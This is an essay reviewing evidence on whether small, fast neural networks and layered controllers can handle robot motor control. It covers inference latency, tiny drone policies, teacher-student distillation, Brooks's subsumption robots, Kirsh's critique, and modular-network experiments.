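At 0 milliseconds, the model receives an image and starts its first run. The chunk of actions arrives at 100 milliseconds, when the first five are already out of date, so the robot starts with the sixth. At 200 milliseconds, the model starts its second run using an image in which the robot is holding a cup securely, but the cup slips a moment later.

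The robot carries on with the first chunk, which was planned as if the cup were still in its hand. The second chunk, planned the same way, takes over at 300 milliseconds. The third run starts at 400 milliseconds, with the first image that shows the cup falling, and its chunk arrives at 500. By then the robot has sent 14 commands since the slip, on time and smoothly, but none of them was based on an image that showed it. If nothing was holding the cup, it has fallen 44 centimetres in that time.

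Real-time chunking doesn't shorten this delay. It might even weaken the correction slightly, because it pulls part of the new plan towards one made before the slip.

Starting runs more often helps. The model could begin a new run as soon as it finished the last, or several copies could run at once with staggered starts. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) develops the second idea. With five copies of the 100-millisecond model, started 20 milliseconds apart, one finishes every 20 milliseconds. The robot gets a newly computed action at every step, but each action still depends on an image 100 milliseconds old.

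The table compares these arrangements when the cup slips just after a run has started. The last row adds a small network that takes 5 milliseconds. The times exclude camera and motor delays.

| Method | Actions per second | Time to first correction | Cup has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out 25 actions, then stop for the next run | 42 on average | 700 ms | 2.4 m |
| New run every 200 ms | 50 | 300 ms | 44 cm |
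| New run every 100 ms | 50 | 200 ms | 20 cm |
| Five staggered copies | 50 | 120 ms | 7 cm |
| Small network, run at every step | 50 | 25 ms | 3 mm |

The last four have the same loop rate but very different reaction times. A model that takes 100 milliseconds to run can't react in less than 100 milliseconds, however it is scheduled. The small network might tighten the grip before the cup is out of reach, if it can recognise a slip.

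Riemer and colleagues proved a version of this point. They divided the reward an agent loses in real time into losses from learning, inaction and delay. Enough staggered copies remove the loss from inaction, but in the worst case the loss from delay on each action is still at least proportional to 1 - p^k, where k is the number of steps the network takes to run and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With a delay of five steps, this expression is 0.05 when p is 0.99 and 0.41 when p is 0.9. It is zero in a fully predictable world, because a good enough model can plan for the moment when its action will take effect.

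Their experiments with video games fit the theory. In *Tetris*, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play if each run had to finish before the next began. Staggered copies scored much higher, even at about a billion parameters. In the Atari game *Krull*, which is predictable, large staggered networks beat the human score despite considerable delay. In *Boxing*, where the opponent moves erratically, delay made it very hard to reach human level.

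The number of copies has to grow in proportion to the time each run takes. Riemer and colleagues gave every copy its own processor core. On a robot with one chip, the copies would have to share the memory bandwidth that already limits a single copy.

Streaming is another partial remedy. Zhao described a model that sends out each small piece of movement as soon as it generates it, instead of finishing the whole chunk first. In a demonstration, an arm using ordinary chunks lost track of a moving block, while an arm using streaming caught it.

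### Making each run shorter

Engineers can also shorten the run itself without reducing the number of parameters, most commonly by lowering precision. In the trading test, going from 16 to 8 bits cut the largest model's latency by 38 percent and increased its profit, but the same model earned nothing with all its layers in 4 bits. In Xu and colleagues' test of π0.5, by contrast, 4-bit weights changed the actions only slightly, so how far precision can be lowered varies between models and methods.

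Leaving out unnecessary work can help as much. Zhao's group trained a robot model to predict future video along with its actions, then skipped the video prediction when running it. The latest version has 16 billion parameters and takes 60 milliseconds per action on a powerful desktop graphics card. Another of Zhao's models can reason in text before it acts, or skip this step and run twice as fast. Skipping the reasoning made no difference to the success rate on 90 percent of tasks, and only long tasks benefited from it.

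These are large gains, and they weaken any argument that relies on today's latency figures. A 60-millisecond model running continuously would react to the slipping cup within 120 milliseconds at worst, the same as five staggered copies of the slower model. But many of the same methods also speed up small networks, so the speed gap between large and small models remains.

### Walking on eight commands a second

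Large models may not need to be very fast if something simpler handles control between their commands. In *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*, Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022) trained policies for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, at rates from 5 to 200 Hz. With a policy that ran only 8 times a second, the real robot walked at 1.5 metres per second, or about 19 centimetres between commands. It also crossed uneven ground and recovered from unexpected pushes.

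The policy didn't control the motors directly. It chose a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and a faster controller turned those targets into torque, or turning force:

torque = k₁ × (target angle - actual angle) - k₂ × joint speed.

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. This fast layer is one line of arithmetic with two fixed settings. The slow policy works more like a planner that decides where the legs should go next.

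Below 5 Hz, the controller could not keep the real robot stable. At 5 Hz, the robot was stable only when moving slowly, and it could not recover once it lost its balance. But the 200 Hz policy made the robot's joints vibrate, probably because it had adapted too closely to the simulated motors it trained on.

The experiment shows that walking can tolerate a low loop rate, but it is much weaker evidence that walking can tolerate a high latency. The policy was a small network that ran quickly, so each command used fresh measurements. A large model with a latency of 125 milliseconds could also give eight commands a second, but each would be based on measurements 125 milliseconds old, so it might not walk as well.

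The effect of control rate also depends on the part of the body. *Hold My Beer* (2025) trained a humanoid to walk while keeping its hand steady, with separate control rates for the legs and the upper body. The legs were most reliable at 50 Hz. After a disturbance, the hand recovered in 0.598 seconds with the upper body at 33 Hz and in 0.167 seconds at 100 Hz.

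## How few parameters a motor skill needs, and what it takes to train them

Small drones are some of the best evidence for the third premise, that many motor skills need little capacity. A quadrotor, which has four propellers, is unstable and needs constant correction, yet a network with about 2,000 parameters can fly one well. But that network does nothing else, relies on other equipment to locate the drone, and took far more computing to train than it takes to run.

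### One policy for ten drones

Changing a quadrotor's propellers or battery often means retuning its controller, and most neural-network controllers work only on the drone they were trained for. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a policy that flew ten different quadrotors without retuning. The policy has 2,084 parameters, and Figure's balance network is about 4,800 times larger. The lightest quadrotor weighed 32 grams, and the heaviest, loaded with water bottles, weighed 2.4 kilograms. One had a flexible frame, although every simulated drone used in training was rigid.

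The policy receives 22 numbers: the drone's position relative to its target (3), orientation (9), velocity (3), rotation speed (3) and the last command sent to each of its four motors (4). The first layer turns these into 16 numbers, using 22 × 16 weights and 16 offsets, or 368 parameters. The middle layer has 1,648 parameters. The last layer has 68 and produces a command for each motor.

In one test, the drones flew a figure of eight every 5.5 seconds and typically strayed 0.20 metres from the intended path. On the Crazyflie, a popular research drone, the error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy trained just for that drone. The small policy also recovered after the researchers hit a drone hard enough to tip it past 90 degrees, and it flew outdoors in gusts of 10 metres per second. It is now being added to PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones. The documentation, PX4's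 *RAPTOR*, still labels it experimental but reports no crashes in testing.

### How the network identifies its drone

Nobody tells the policy which drone it is flying. It has to infer this from how the drone responds, which requires a memory. The middle layer is recurrent, meaning that it receives its own previous output along with the new measurements. Its memory consists of 16 numbers. At every step, the layer calculates a proposed replacement for each number and mixes it with the old value:

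new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × proposed value.

The network recalculates z, a value between 0 and 1, each time. When z is close to 1, the stored number hardly changes, so the network can retain information it has inferred about the drone.

Suppose two drones both run their motors at 60 percent of maximum thrust. One can lift twice its own weight, so it pushes up with 1.2 times its weight and accelerates upwards at about 2 metres per second squared. The other can lift four times its weight, so it accelerates at about 14 metres per second squared. After one step of this policy, a hundredth of a second, their speeds differ by 0.12 metres per second. The policy's inputs include its last command and the new velocity, which are enough to distinguish the two drones within a few steps, once the motors have had time to speed up.

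Eschmann and colleagues checked whether the memory contains this information by using a weighted sum of its 16 numbers to predict how much each of 1,000 simulated drones could lift relative to its weight. On flights not used to fit the weights, the sum explained 95 percent of the variation in this ratio, although nobody had trained the policy to estimate it.

The adaptation has limits. The training drones could lift at most 5 times their weight, and a simulated drone that could lift 12 times its weight flew stably but at clearly the wrong height. Some real drones bobbed up and down, which the researchers reproduced in simulation by delaying the velocity measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Late measurements can therefore make a drone fly badly even when a tiny network computes its output almost instantly.

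### Whether a larger network would fly better

Eschmann and colleagues measured how long simulated flights lasted with networks of several sizes. They found a trade-off between computation and flight length, and chose a fairly small network because a larger one would use more computation on every flight. But once the drones stop crashing, a sloppy policy flies for as long as a precise one, so the test doesn't show whether a larger network would follow a path more closely.

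They also compared their policy with another group's adaptive policy, which has 114,872 parameters, 55 times as many. They compared only size, not flight performance, because the larger policy needed more computing power than any of the ten drones had. The larger policy also had a narrower task, since a separate controller specified how much thrust to produce and how fast to rotate.

Better evidence about network size comes from a flapping-wing robot that weighs 750 milligrams and is 4 centimetres across. Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025), in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, flew it with networks that had two hidden layers of n neurons each. Each network needs n² + 17n multiplications per run, which is 18,560 for 128 neurons and 200 for 8. With the 8-neuron network, the robot could still perform a fast sideways dash, but its position error was 126 percent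 larger.

Running the 128-neuron network 50 times a second instead of 1,000 increased the position error by 472 percent and lowered the success rate by 60 percent.

| Neurons per layer | Runs per second | Multiplications per second | Increase in position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,000 | 18.6 million | (baseline) |
| 128 | 50 | 0.93 million | 472% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.2 million | 126% |

The small, fast network did much better than the larger, slower one and used less than a quarter of the computing. This is the trade-off we would expect from the argument for small models, shown on a real robot. But the test covered a single manoeuvre with only a few flights per setting, and speed should matter most for a very light, unstable robot like this one. The larger network was also clearly the best when it could run at full speed, so its extra capacity was useful.

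### A thousand small teachers

The 2,084 parameters of the drone policy came out of a much larger training process:

1. Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors that differed in mass, arm length, motor delay and other physical properties.
2. They trained a separate teacher network for each one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Each teacher practised for a million steps, which took 31 minutes on one processor core.
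3. They had the student network fly all the simulated drones. At every step, they calculated which motor commands that drone's own teacher would have given in the same situation.
4. They adjusted the student's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its commands and the teacher's.

After a short warm-up in which the teachers flew, the student did all the flying. Its own mistakes therefore led it into difficult situations, and it learned what a teacher would do in them. The teachers also had information the student lacked, including the exact motor speeds and the force of the wind.

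If each step again represents a hundredth of a second, the teachers practised for a total of about 116 days of simulated flight. This took about 34 hours on a 16-core laptop, and distilling the teachers into the student took another 1.9 hours. That is a lot of computation for 2,084 parameters, but much less than was used to train Figure's balance network.

The paper describes the teachers as about 55 times larger than the student in one passage and more than three times larger in another. The second figure is almost certainly right, because the teacher network it describes, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, would have about 6,300 parameters. The "55 times" probably belongs to the comparison with the 114,872-parameter policy.

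The strong conclusion is that embodied control needs no large model, even in training. The drone policy supports this, though only for one narrow skill. Its training needed a large number of specialist teachers, but each had only 6,300 parameters.

The researchers first tried to train a single recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, without teachers. Training was very slow and showed no signs of converging.

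### Letting the teacher take its time

The participant in the online discussion suggested training robots in general in a similar way, using a simulation that pauses for as long as the teacher needs to choose each action. The simulation moves forward a step after each action and resets when something goes wrong. A fast student then learns to imitate the teacher.

The main reason to expect a small model to learn a motor skill from a teacher is that imitation is easier than trial and error. A robot that learns to walk by trial and error might fall over after 300 actions and get a low score that doesn't show which action was the mistake. A student that imitates a teacher gets the correct action for each of the 300. It also can't fail during training by responding too late.

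The participant thought language models show the same pattern. In this view, nobody can train a very small model to reason well from scratch, but a huge model can learn from the world's text and then generate training material for small ones. Training a big model first would then be the surest way to get a small one that reasons well.

For robots, the proposal depends more on the teacher being slow than on it being big. The participant imagined teachers that were small but deep, and students that were wider and therefore faster. The student could even have more parameters than its teacher.

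The flapping robot follows this plan closely. According to MIT News, hand-tuning limited the performance of its earlier controller. For the new one, Hsiao and colleagues began with a program that, at every step, searches for the best sequence of forces over the next 100 steps, given how hard the wings can push. This search is too slow to repeat 1,000 times a second in flight, so they ran it in simulation and trained a network to copy the results.

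They needed surprisingly few demonstrations. For each moment of a simulated flight, they calculated how the best command would change if the robot were slightly off course:

new command = planned command + K × (actual state − planned state).

K is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each small deviation. Using K, the researchers could generate 100 to 200 extra examples for every moment without repeating the search, which turned one demonstration into as many as 400,000 examples. They then improved the network with a few more full demonstrations.

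The finished network takes a few microseconds to run on a desktop processor. With it, the robot reached 197 centimetres per second, more than five times the previous best for a robot of this kind following a path, and did ten somersaults in 11 seconds.

The teacher was a planning program with no neural network. It had time to search and a good mathematical model of the robot. The student networks could do much less than the teacher. Each learned to fly one planned path, with the time since take-off as one of its inputs. If the robot strayed too far from what the network had trained on, a conventional controller took over and landed it.

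### Small policies that learned without a teacher

Researchers have also trained small policies directly. In a linear policy, the simplest kind, each motor command is a weighted sum of the measurements. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) showed that linear policies could perform a standard set of simulated movement tasks about as well as neural networks.

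In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies with an even simpler method. They made small random changes to the weights, tried each change in both directions, and moved the weights towards whatever scored better. The simulated humanoid has 376 measurements and 17 motor commands, so its linear policy has 6,392 weights. The simplest swimmer needs only 16. The method needed as little practice as the best existing ones and used at least 15 times less computing, although its results varied a lot between attempts.

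These results reflect the tasks as much as the policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the standard training setup was so narrow that policies learned little more than a single trajectory. Policies trained from more varied starting positions could recover from large pushes.

The policy that slightly outperformed the 2,084-parameter one on the real Crazyflie drone learned by reinforcement learning, as did all 1,000 teachers. The University of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group instead trained a policy for a real drone using a model of the drone's motion, partly learned from real flights. They used the model to calculate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the flight a few steps later, and changed the parameters accordingly. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and more than 65,000 parameters, which is still tiny compared with a VLA.

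A small model can learn a single motor skill directly, without a teacher, when the body stays the same and a simulation can score each attempt quickly. Teachers helped in the two harder cases, one where a single policy had to adapt to many bodies and one where finding the best action took a long search. Neither case needed a teacher with many parameters, so the claim that the surest way to get a small model is to train a big one first is too strong for single motor skills.

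### Why so little can be enough

This is partly because the drone's situation fits into 22 numbers, so its network has far fewer combinations of inputs to deal with than one that receives a picture.

The task is also more uniform than it looks, because all the simulated quadrotors obey the same equations of motion and differ only in 11 constants. Another participant in the online discussion argued more generally that physics has a few rules that apply everywhere, so a network can learn them once and reuse them. Knowledge of the world takes up more room because it is largely made up of separate facts, such as that cacti grow in deserts, which can't be derived from the laws of motion or from one another.

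The body can also reduce the number of parameters a controller needs. In *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) studied mathematically how large a network must be to produce every behaviour a given body is capable of. A network that could give any response to any combination of sensor readings would need a number of parameters that grows exponentially. But many different policies make a body move in exactly the same way, and the network needs to be able to represent only one policy for each behaviour.

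A walking robot with ten on-off sensors has 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of sensor readings, so a complete table of responses for one motor has 1,024 entries. If the robot's legs and the ground allow only 12 of these combinations, a table with just those 12 entries produces the same behaviour. Similarly, if a leg has reached the end of its range, every command to push it further has the same result, so the controller doesn't have to choose between them.

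Montúfar and colleagues tested the theory on a six-legged walking machine, and the predicted network size was close to the smallest that worked. The machine is a favourable case because a six-legged body doesn't easily fall over. A quadrotor's body makes control much less easy, so the small drone policies probably owe their small size more to having few measurements and a narrow task.

### When the network has to see

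The policies for all the flying robots above received the robot's position and speed from separate systems. For the flapping robot, six cameras around the room tracked reflective markers on its body about 400 times a second. Separate software on the quadrotors estimated their orientation, and several quadrotors received their velocity from a tracking system in the room. The policies' parameter counts don't include these tracking systems or the estimation software.

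The drone policy would have to be much larger if it worked from images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the policy received that picture instead of its 22 measurements, its first layer would grow from 368 parameters to 2.4 million. Networks that process images avoid most of this growth by applying the same small filters to every part of the picture, but they still need many more parameters than the drone policy has.

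Ramin Hasani, Daniela Rus and others based a well-known self-driving network with 19 neurons on the nervous system of a worm with 302, according to Science News Explores' *The brain of a tiny worm inspired a new type of AI*. The network kept a car in its lane better than Rus's earlier one, which had tens of thousands of neurons and half a million connections.

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) use an image-processing network to reduce each camera picture to 32 numbers. The 19 neurons receive only those numbers. The whole system has about 75,000 trainable parameters, which is still less than a hundredth the size of Figure's balance network, so seeing well enough to follow a road doesn't require a large model either.

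The same group later trained a drone to fly to an object, such as a red chair, using 34 neurons and about 12,000 connections. Thirty-four neurons can have at most 1,156 (34 × 34) direct connections among themselves, so most of the 12,000 must lie elsewhere, presumably in whatever supplies the neurons with information. When the researchers put the chair much farther away than in the training videos, the drone reached it nine times out of ten with this network, but never with a more typical network trained on the same videos. A small network can therefore work in some unfamiliar situations, at least when the goal is always the same.

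| Task | Size of the policy | What it receives | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid walking | 6,392 parameters | Exact measurements from the simulator | Trial and error |
| Flying ten quadrotors | 2,084 parameters | Position and motion from other systems | 1,000 small teachers |
| Insect-sized robot's dash | About 200 to 18,560 weights | Position and motion from other systems | A slow planning program |
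| Keeping a car in its lane | About 75,000 parameters | Camera pictures | Recordings of human drivers |
| Flying to a chair | 34 neurons, 12,000 connections | Camera pictures | Recordings of a human pilot |

The two policies that used visual input both learned from people. Neither had a large artificial network as a teacher, but a human driver is not a small, simple controller.

### What it costs to run

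If each parameter takes 4 bytes, the 2,084-parameter policy needs about 8 kilobytes of memory. A VLA with 7 billion parameters needs more than a million times as much. Even on the drone with the weakest processor, the small policy used less than 10 percent of the available computing power.

A chip that costs about $5 can control a flying robot. In *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026) used one to fly a butterfly-like robot weighing less than 30 grams. Their controller had two spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses as biological neurons do. One network estimated the robot's state from raw sensor data. The other adjusted a rhythm generator that drove the wings, so it didn't have to produce every wingbeat itself.

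The spiking controller took 680 microseconds per run, fast enough for more than 1,400 runs a second, and drew 0.027 watts. A conventional neural network on the same chip took 1,059 microseconds and drew 0.033 watts, so the spiking controller used about half as much energy per run.

At this scale, making the controller smaller may save very little weight or power. The group behind the somersaulting robot has since built a 1.29-gram version that carries its own sensors and computer. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot's chip weighs 7 milligrams and updates the controller 480 times a second, using about a quarter of one of its two processor cores. All the electronics draw at most 0.12 watts, while the artificial muscles draw 2.04 watts. *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe,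 2026) reports that the robot still depends on an external power supply.

The new version is weaker evidence for small neural networks than it might seem, because the paper mentions no neural network or training. Three standard filters combine noisy measurements to estimate the robot's orientation, height and sideways motion, and a feedback controller uses the results. The filters for height and sideways motion only multiply two-by-two tables of numbers. For a skill this narrow, conventional engineering can need as little computation as a tiny network.

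Sensing limited the robot more than computing did. When it hovered using its own sensors instead of the cameras in the room, its position error rose by 65 percent. Moving the calculations from a desktop computer to the 7-milligram chip had a much smaller effect.

The robot has also flown around obstacles and landed on a sunflower, but a desktop computer did the calculations and a person steered with a joystick. The controller kept the robot stable and adjusted its height, while the person recognised the flower and chose the route. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a program replacing the person would need to update its plan only once or twice a second, and they think it could run on the same chip.

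## Building behaviour from simple control layers

The fourth premise is that simple, fast controllers, stacked in layers, can produce competent behaviour. The main evidence is Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s. They support the premise well for moving around without hitting things, but much less well for tasks that depend on things the robot can't currently sense.

### Avoid, wander, explore

Until the mid-1980s, most robot software ran four steps in order. It sensed the robot's surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and carried it out. The robot couldn't function until all four steps worked, and a slow step delayed the others.

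In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) built a robot's control system in layers that each added one kind of behaviour, finishing and testing the lowest layer before adding the next. The layers consisted of small modules with at most 16 states each, which sent short messages along fixed connections and shared no memory. A higher layer could take over from a lower one by suppression, which replaces a message on its way into a module, or by inhibition, which blocks a message on its way out. Both end after a set time, so the lower layer regains control if the higher one stops sending messages.

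Brooks's first robot was a wheeled machine about 75 centimetres tall, with a ring of 12 sonars. It had three layers:

- **Avoid.** One module treats every object the sonars detect as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so a chair half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. The module adds up the pushes, and if the total is large, another module drives the robot away. A third stops the robot if something is straight ahead.
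- **Wander.** About every ten seconds, a module picks a new heading. Another module combines this heading with the total push and sends the result to the motors, replacing the avoid layer's own command.
- **Explore.** When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module blocks the wandering and starts a search for a clear corridor. A planning module then sends headings towards the far end, and these replace the wandering ones.

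If someone steps in front of the robot while it is exploring, the planning module keeps sending the heading for the far end of the corridor, and the wander layer bends that heading around the person. The planning module receives a running total of how far the robot has actually moved and turned, so it can correct the course afterwards. In the laboratory, the robot usually reached its goal even when people walked in front of it.

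The robot could also escape a trap that Brooks had not planned for. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out. The module that starts a search responds to idleness, whatever the cause, so the robot looked for another corridor and drove off.

In this design, a slow layer doesn't delay a fast one, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the planning module is late. This is true however large the slow layer is, as it is in the newer robots that pair a large model with a small one.

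Brooks's 1986 robot was a modest success. He had planned eight levels of competence, up to reasoning about how objects behave, and had finished two and started a third. The robot had wandered around for a few hours, with a separate machine doing most of its computing. Brooks was not yet against models of the world, and called map-making "of crucial importance". By 1990 he had become more radical. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, as quoted in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, he called the symbol system hypothesis (roughly, the idea that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols) "fundamentally flawed".

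### Genghis

Genghis was a six-legged robot the size of a football, with 12 motors, 21 sensors and 57 small modules. Each leg had one motor to swing it forwards and back and another to lift it. It walked like this:

1. A timing module tells one or more legs to lift.
2. Whenever a leg is in the air, a module belonging to that leg swings it forwards.
3. Another module belonging to the leg lowers it again.
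4. A balancing module adds up the positions of all six legs. If they are too far forward overall, it moves the legs on the ground back a little, which pushes the body forwards.

Brooks then added layers that lifted a leg higher when it met an obstacle, kept the body level on slopes, and made the robot follow people that its infrared sensors detected. None of this needed a map or a plan of where to put each foot.

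Genghis has a little central control, since its timing and balancing modules serve the whole body, though people often describe it as having none. It is still good evidence that walking can come from very simple parts, at least on six legs, where balance is easy.

### Three meanings of "many"

People who recommend "many small models" may mean quite different designs. In an override design, independent layers each produce a complete command, and one layer's command replaces another's. In a command hierarchy, an upper layer sets a goal and a lower layer works out how to reach it. In a summing design, many controllers act in parallel and the robot adds up or averages their outputs.

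Suppose a robot is heading for a door straight ahead, with a post in the way. It has to turn at least 30 degrees to clear the post. One small network steers towards the door, so it outputs a turn of 0 degrees. Another steers away from obstacles and, on its own, would output a turn of 90 degrees.

| Design | Turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override, door network has priority | 0° | Hits the post |
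| Override, obstacle network has priority | 90° | Clears the post but goes well off course |
| Command hierarchy | 30° | Clears the post and stays close to its course |
| Average with equal weights | 45° | Clears the post |
| Average, door network counts three times as much | 22.5° | Hits the post |

The command hierarchy works best here because the obstacle network receives the door's direction as a requested heading and outputs the safe heading closest to it. But someone has to design or train the obstacle network to accept such requests, so the two networks are no longer independent.

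The designs also fail differently if the door network freezes. A robot that uses override falls back on avoiding obstacles, which is safe but makes no progress towards the door. In a command hierarchy, the robot may keep heading for a door that someone has since closed.

Brooks's first robot combined control signals in all three ways. Its avoid layer summed the pushes away from obstacles, its wander layer overrode the avoid layer, and its explore layer passed headings down for the wander layer to adjust. Figure's Helix is a command hierarchy, in which a higher layer sends commands to a lower one. Because these designs differ, evidence that one works is only weak evidence for the others.

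### Too many layers to arbitrate

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, credits subsumption with a dramatic early success in moving robots around without collisions, but argues that it then reached its limit with Herbert, the can-collecting robot. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing a whole can retrieval without a fault, and wrote that no later robot built purely on subsumption had matched Herbert.

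One likely reason is that overriding gets harder to manage as layers accumulate. Among 3 behaviours, at most 3 pairs can conflict, but among 20, up to 190 can. Gat quotes Hartley, who had tried the method and found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones. Even a small change to the vehicle could require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that the fixed order was sometimes wrong, because a low layer should occasionally override a high one.

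Tooth, a robot completed in 1989, also had layers, but its higher layers guided the lower ones instead of overriding them, which makes it closer to a command hierarchy. Using two tiny processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each, it found styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing. The comparison with Herbert isn't quite fair, because Herbert had the harder job of finding its cans by vision. Still, Tooth is impressive evidence that a robot can do a lot with little computing if its layers fit together well.

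Tooth's one serious drawback was that giving it a different job meant rewriting its program. Around 1990, at least three groups solved this in much the same way. They kept a fast feedback controller at the bottom, put a slow planner at the top, and added a layer in between that chose which skill to run next. Jonathan Connell, who had built Herbert, led one of the groups. Gat led another, so *On Three-Layer Architectures* is partly a case for its author's own design. Still, these groups knew fast control layers well, and their decision to add a slow planner is fairly strong evidence that fast layers alone were not enough.

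### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, made the best-known philosophical case against Brooks. Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts, only good perception and well-coordinated skills. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Acting on present cues alone works only if those cues are enough to pick an action that won't cause irreversible trouble later.
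2. Many human activities don't meet this condition. Examples are predicting what other people will do, preparing for dangers that are out of sight, following a recipe or advice, making room in a full refrigerator, and most conversation.
3. Such activities make up a large part of ordinary life.
4. They require concepts, because a person has to think about things that are absent, hypothetical or abstract.
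5. So layers that respond only to present cues can't produce a large part of ordinary human behaviour.

Kirsh illustrates the first premise with jigsaw puzzles, which meet the condition. A player can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never makes a later one impossible to place. Making tea for guests is different because, although pouring and stirring can run on cues, somebody has to work out how many cups to bring and whether the loaded tray can be carried safely to the parlour.

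The first two premises seem right to me insofar as any robot builder would accept them, but whether the third is right depends on how one counts.

A person making tea spends most of the time walking, pouring and stirring, but makes most of the decisions that can ruin the tea before the kettle boils.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A task that depends on things that aren't present needs memory or prediction, but it doesn't obviously need concepts. Kirsh accepts that simple state machines could handle simple futures, and that a system might have concepts without containing anything that looks like a symbol. The drone policy with 2,084 parameters uses more than present cues, because it retains information about how its drone responded. So the objection is strong against robots that only react, but much weaker against small networks with memory. It doesn't settle how big a network must be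 to plan a task like preparing a tea tray.

Kirsh also makes a point about learning that bears more directly on size. A robot that recognises a drinks can by a streak of red and a shiny circle can't use that skill on a coffee cup, and adding a layer for every new object soon becomes unmanageable. The robot needs a more general concept of what makes something graspable.

A fixed ranking of control layers works for an insect that should always flee before it feeds. But a household robot making a midnight snack has to weigh competing goals such as taste, diet and appearance, and no fixed order of layers is right every time.

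### Brooks's replies

In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks answered critics partly by pointing to newer robots that used representations, plans, goals and learning without the usual central machinery. One was Toto, which Maja Matarić built in Brooks's group. Its map was a network of small modules, one for each landmark. When someone chose a destination, that landmark's module sent out a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the robot followed the signal back to its source.

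Toto could therefore head for a place it couldn't see, which answers part of Kirsh's objection. But Toto also supports part of the objection, because its map is a model of the world even though it is spread over many modules. The map also holds only places, which are much easier to store this way than advice or other people's intentions.

Brooks also argued that reasoning is probably fairly easy once perception and movement exist, because those took evolution far longer to produce. Kirsh instead thought that human skills grew quickly because language let people pass on what they learned much faster than genes could. If that is right, the brief history of reasoning is weak evidence of how much machinery it takes.

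Brooks conceded in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that nothing built by then came close to what many people hoped for. The biggest practical success came later, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner from iRobot, which Brooks co-founded. Early Roombas cleaned floors without a map, by spiralling, following walls and turning away from whatever they bumped into. Later models added maps, which let them clean in neat rows and go to a particular room.

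Brooks is still sceptical of the mainstream. In 2025 he wrote that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because hands rely heavily on touch, which videos don't record. This fits his old emphasis on sensing, but his point is about data and isn't an argument for small networks.

### Modular networks against centralised ones

Two papers from 2026 test layered designs more directly, by training modular and centralised networks of about the same size on the same task. In Staples (2026), *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, a simulated animal has to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. The modular network has four local controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each outputs a proposed movement and a priority. An arbiter then turns the priorities into weights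 and adds up the weighted movements.

Staples compared it with a plain network without memory and with a recurrent network, which has the same kind of memory as the drone policy. The scores below are averages over separate training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Controller | Parameters | Score, three runs | Score, six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
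| Modular | 476,063 | −515 ± 471 | −2,799 ± 964 |
| Recurrent | 464,133 | −987 ± 1,244 | −3,778 ± 628 |
| No memory | 438,021 | −2,880 ± 718 | −4,728 ± 772 |

The modular controller came first both times, but with so few runs and so much variation, its lead over the recurrent network could be luck. All three controllers did far worse in the six-run experiment, and Staples doesn't explain why.

None of them was very good at the task. Each step within the predator's reach lowers the score by at least 26 points, so a score of −2,799 suggests that even the modular controller was within reach for around 100 steps of an episode, out of a maximum of 256. By the end of training, the arbiter was giving nearly all the weight to a single local controller at any moment. It may have been switching decisively between behaviours, or using the same controller almost all the time.

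*Insect-inspired distributed reinforcement learning for active flow control* (Natarajan and Staples, 2026) tested a similar design more carefully. The main task was to keep three zones of a simulated cooling system at the right temperature using a pump, a heater and three valves. The networks each had about 480,000 parameters, matched to within 0.1 percent, and each design had ten training runs. The modular network held all three zones within 2 degrees of the target for a full minute in 29 percent of test episodes. The network without memory did so in 1 percent, and the recurrent network never did.

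They then removed or changed one part at a time and retrained the network. No single part turned out to be responsible for the advantage:

| Change | Increase in temperature error |
|---|---|
| Fixed, equal weights instead of a learned arbiter | 0.5% |
| No heading-style memory | 3% |
| No associative memory | 5% |
| Scrambled inputs to the local controllers | 11% |
| No memory carried between decisions | 12% |
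| One shared controller instead of four | 19% |
| Only four simple role networks and a basic router left | 86% |

The learned arbiter, the part most like Brooks's way of choosing between layers, made almost no difference to the final error, although the network learned more slowly without it. Separate controllers with their own inputs helped more. The version in the last row did about as badly as the ordinary networks, so the parts seem to make up for one another when only one is missing.

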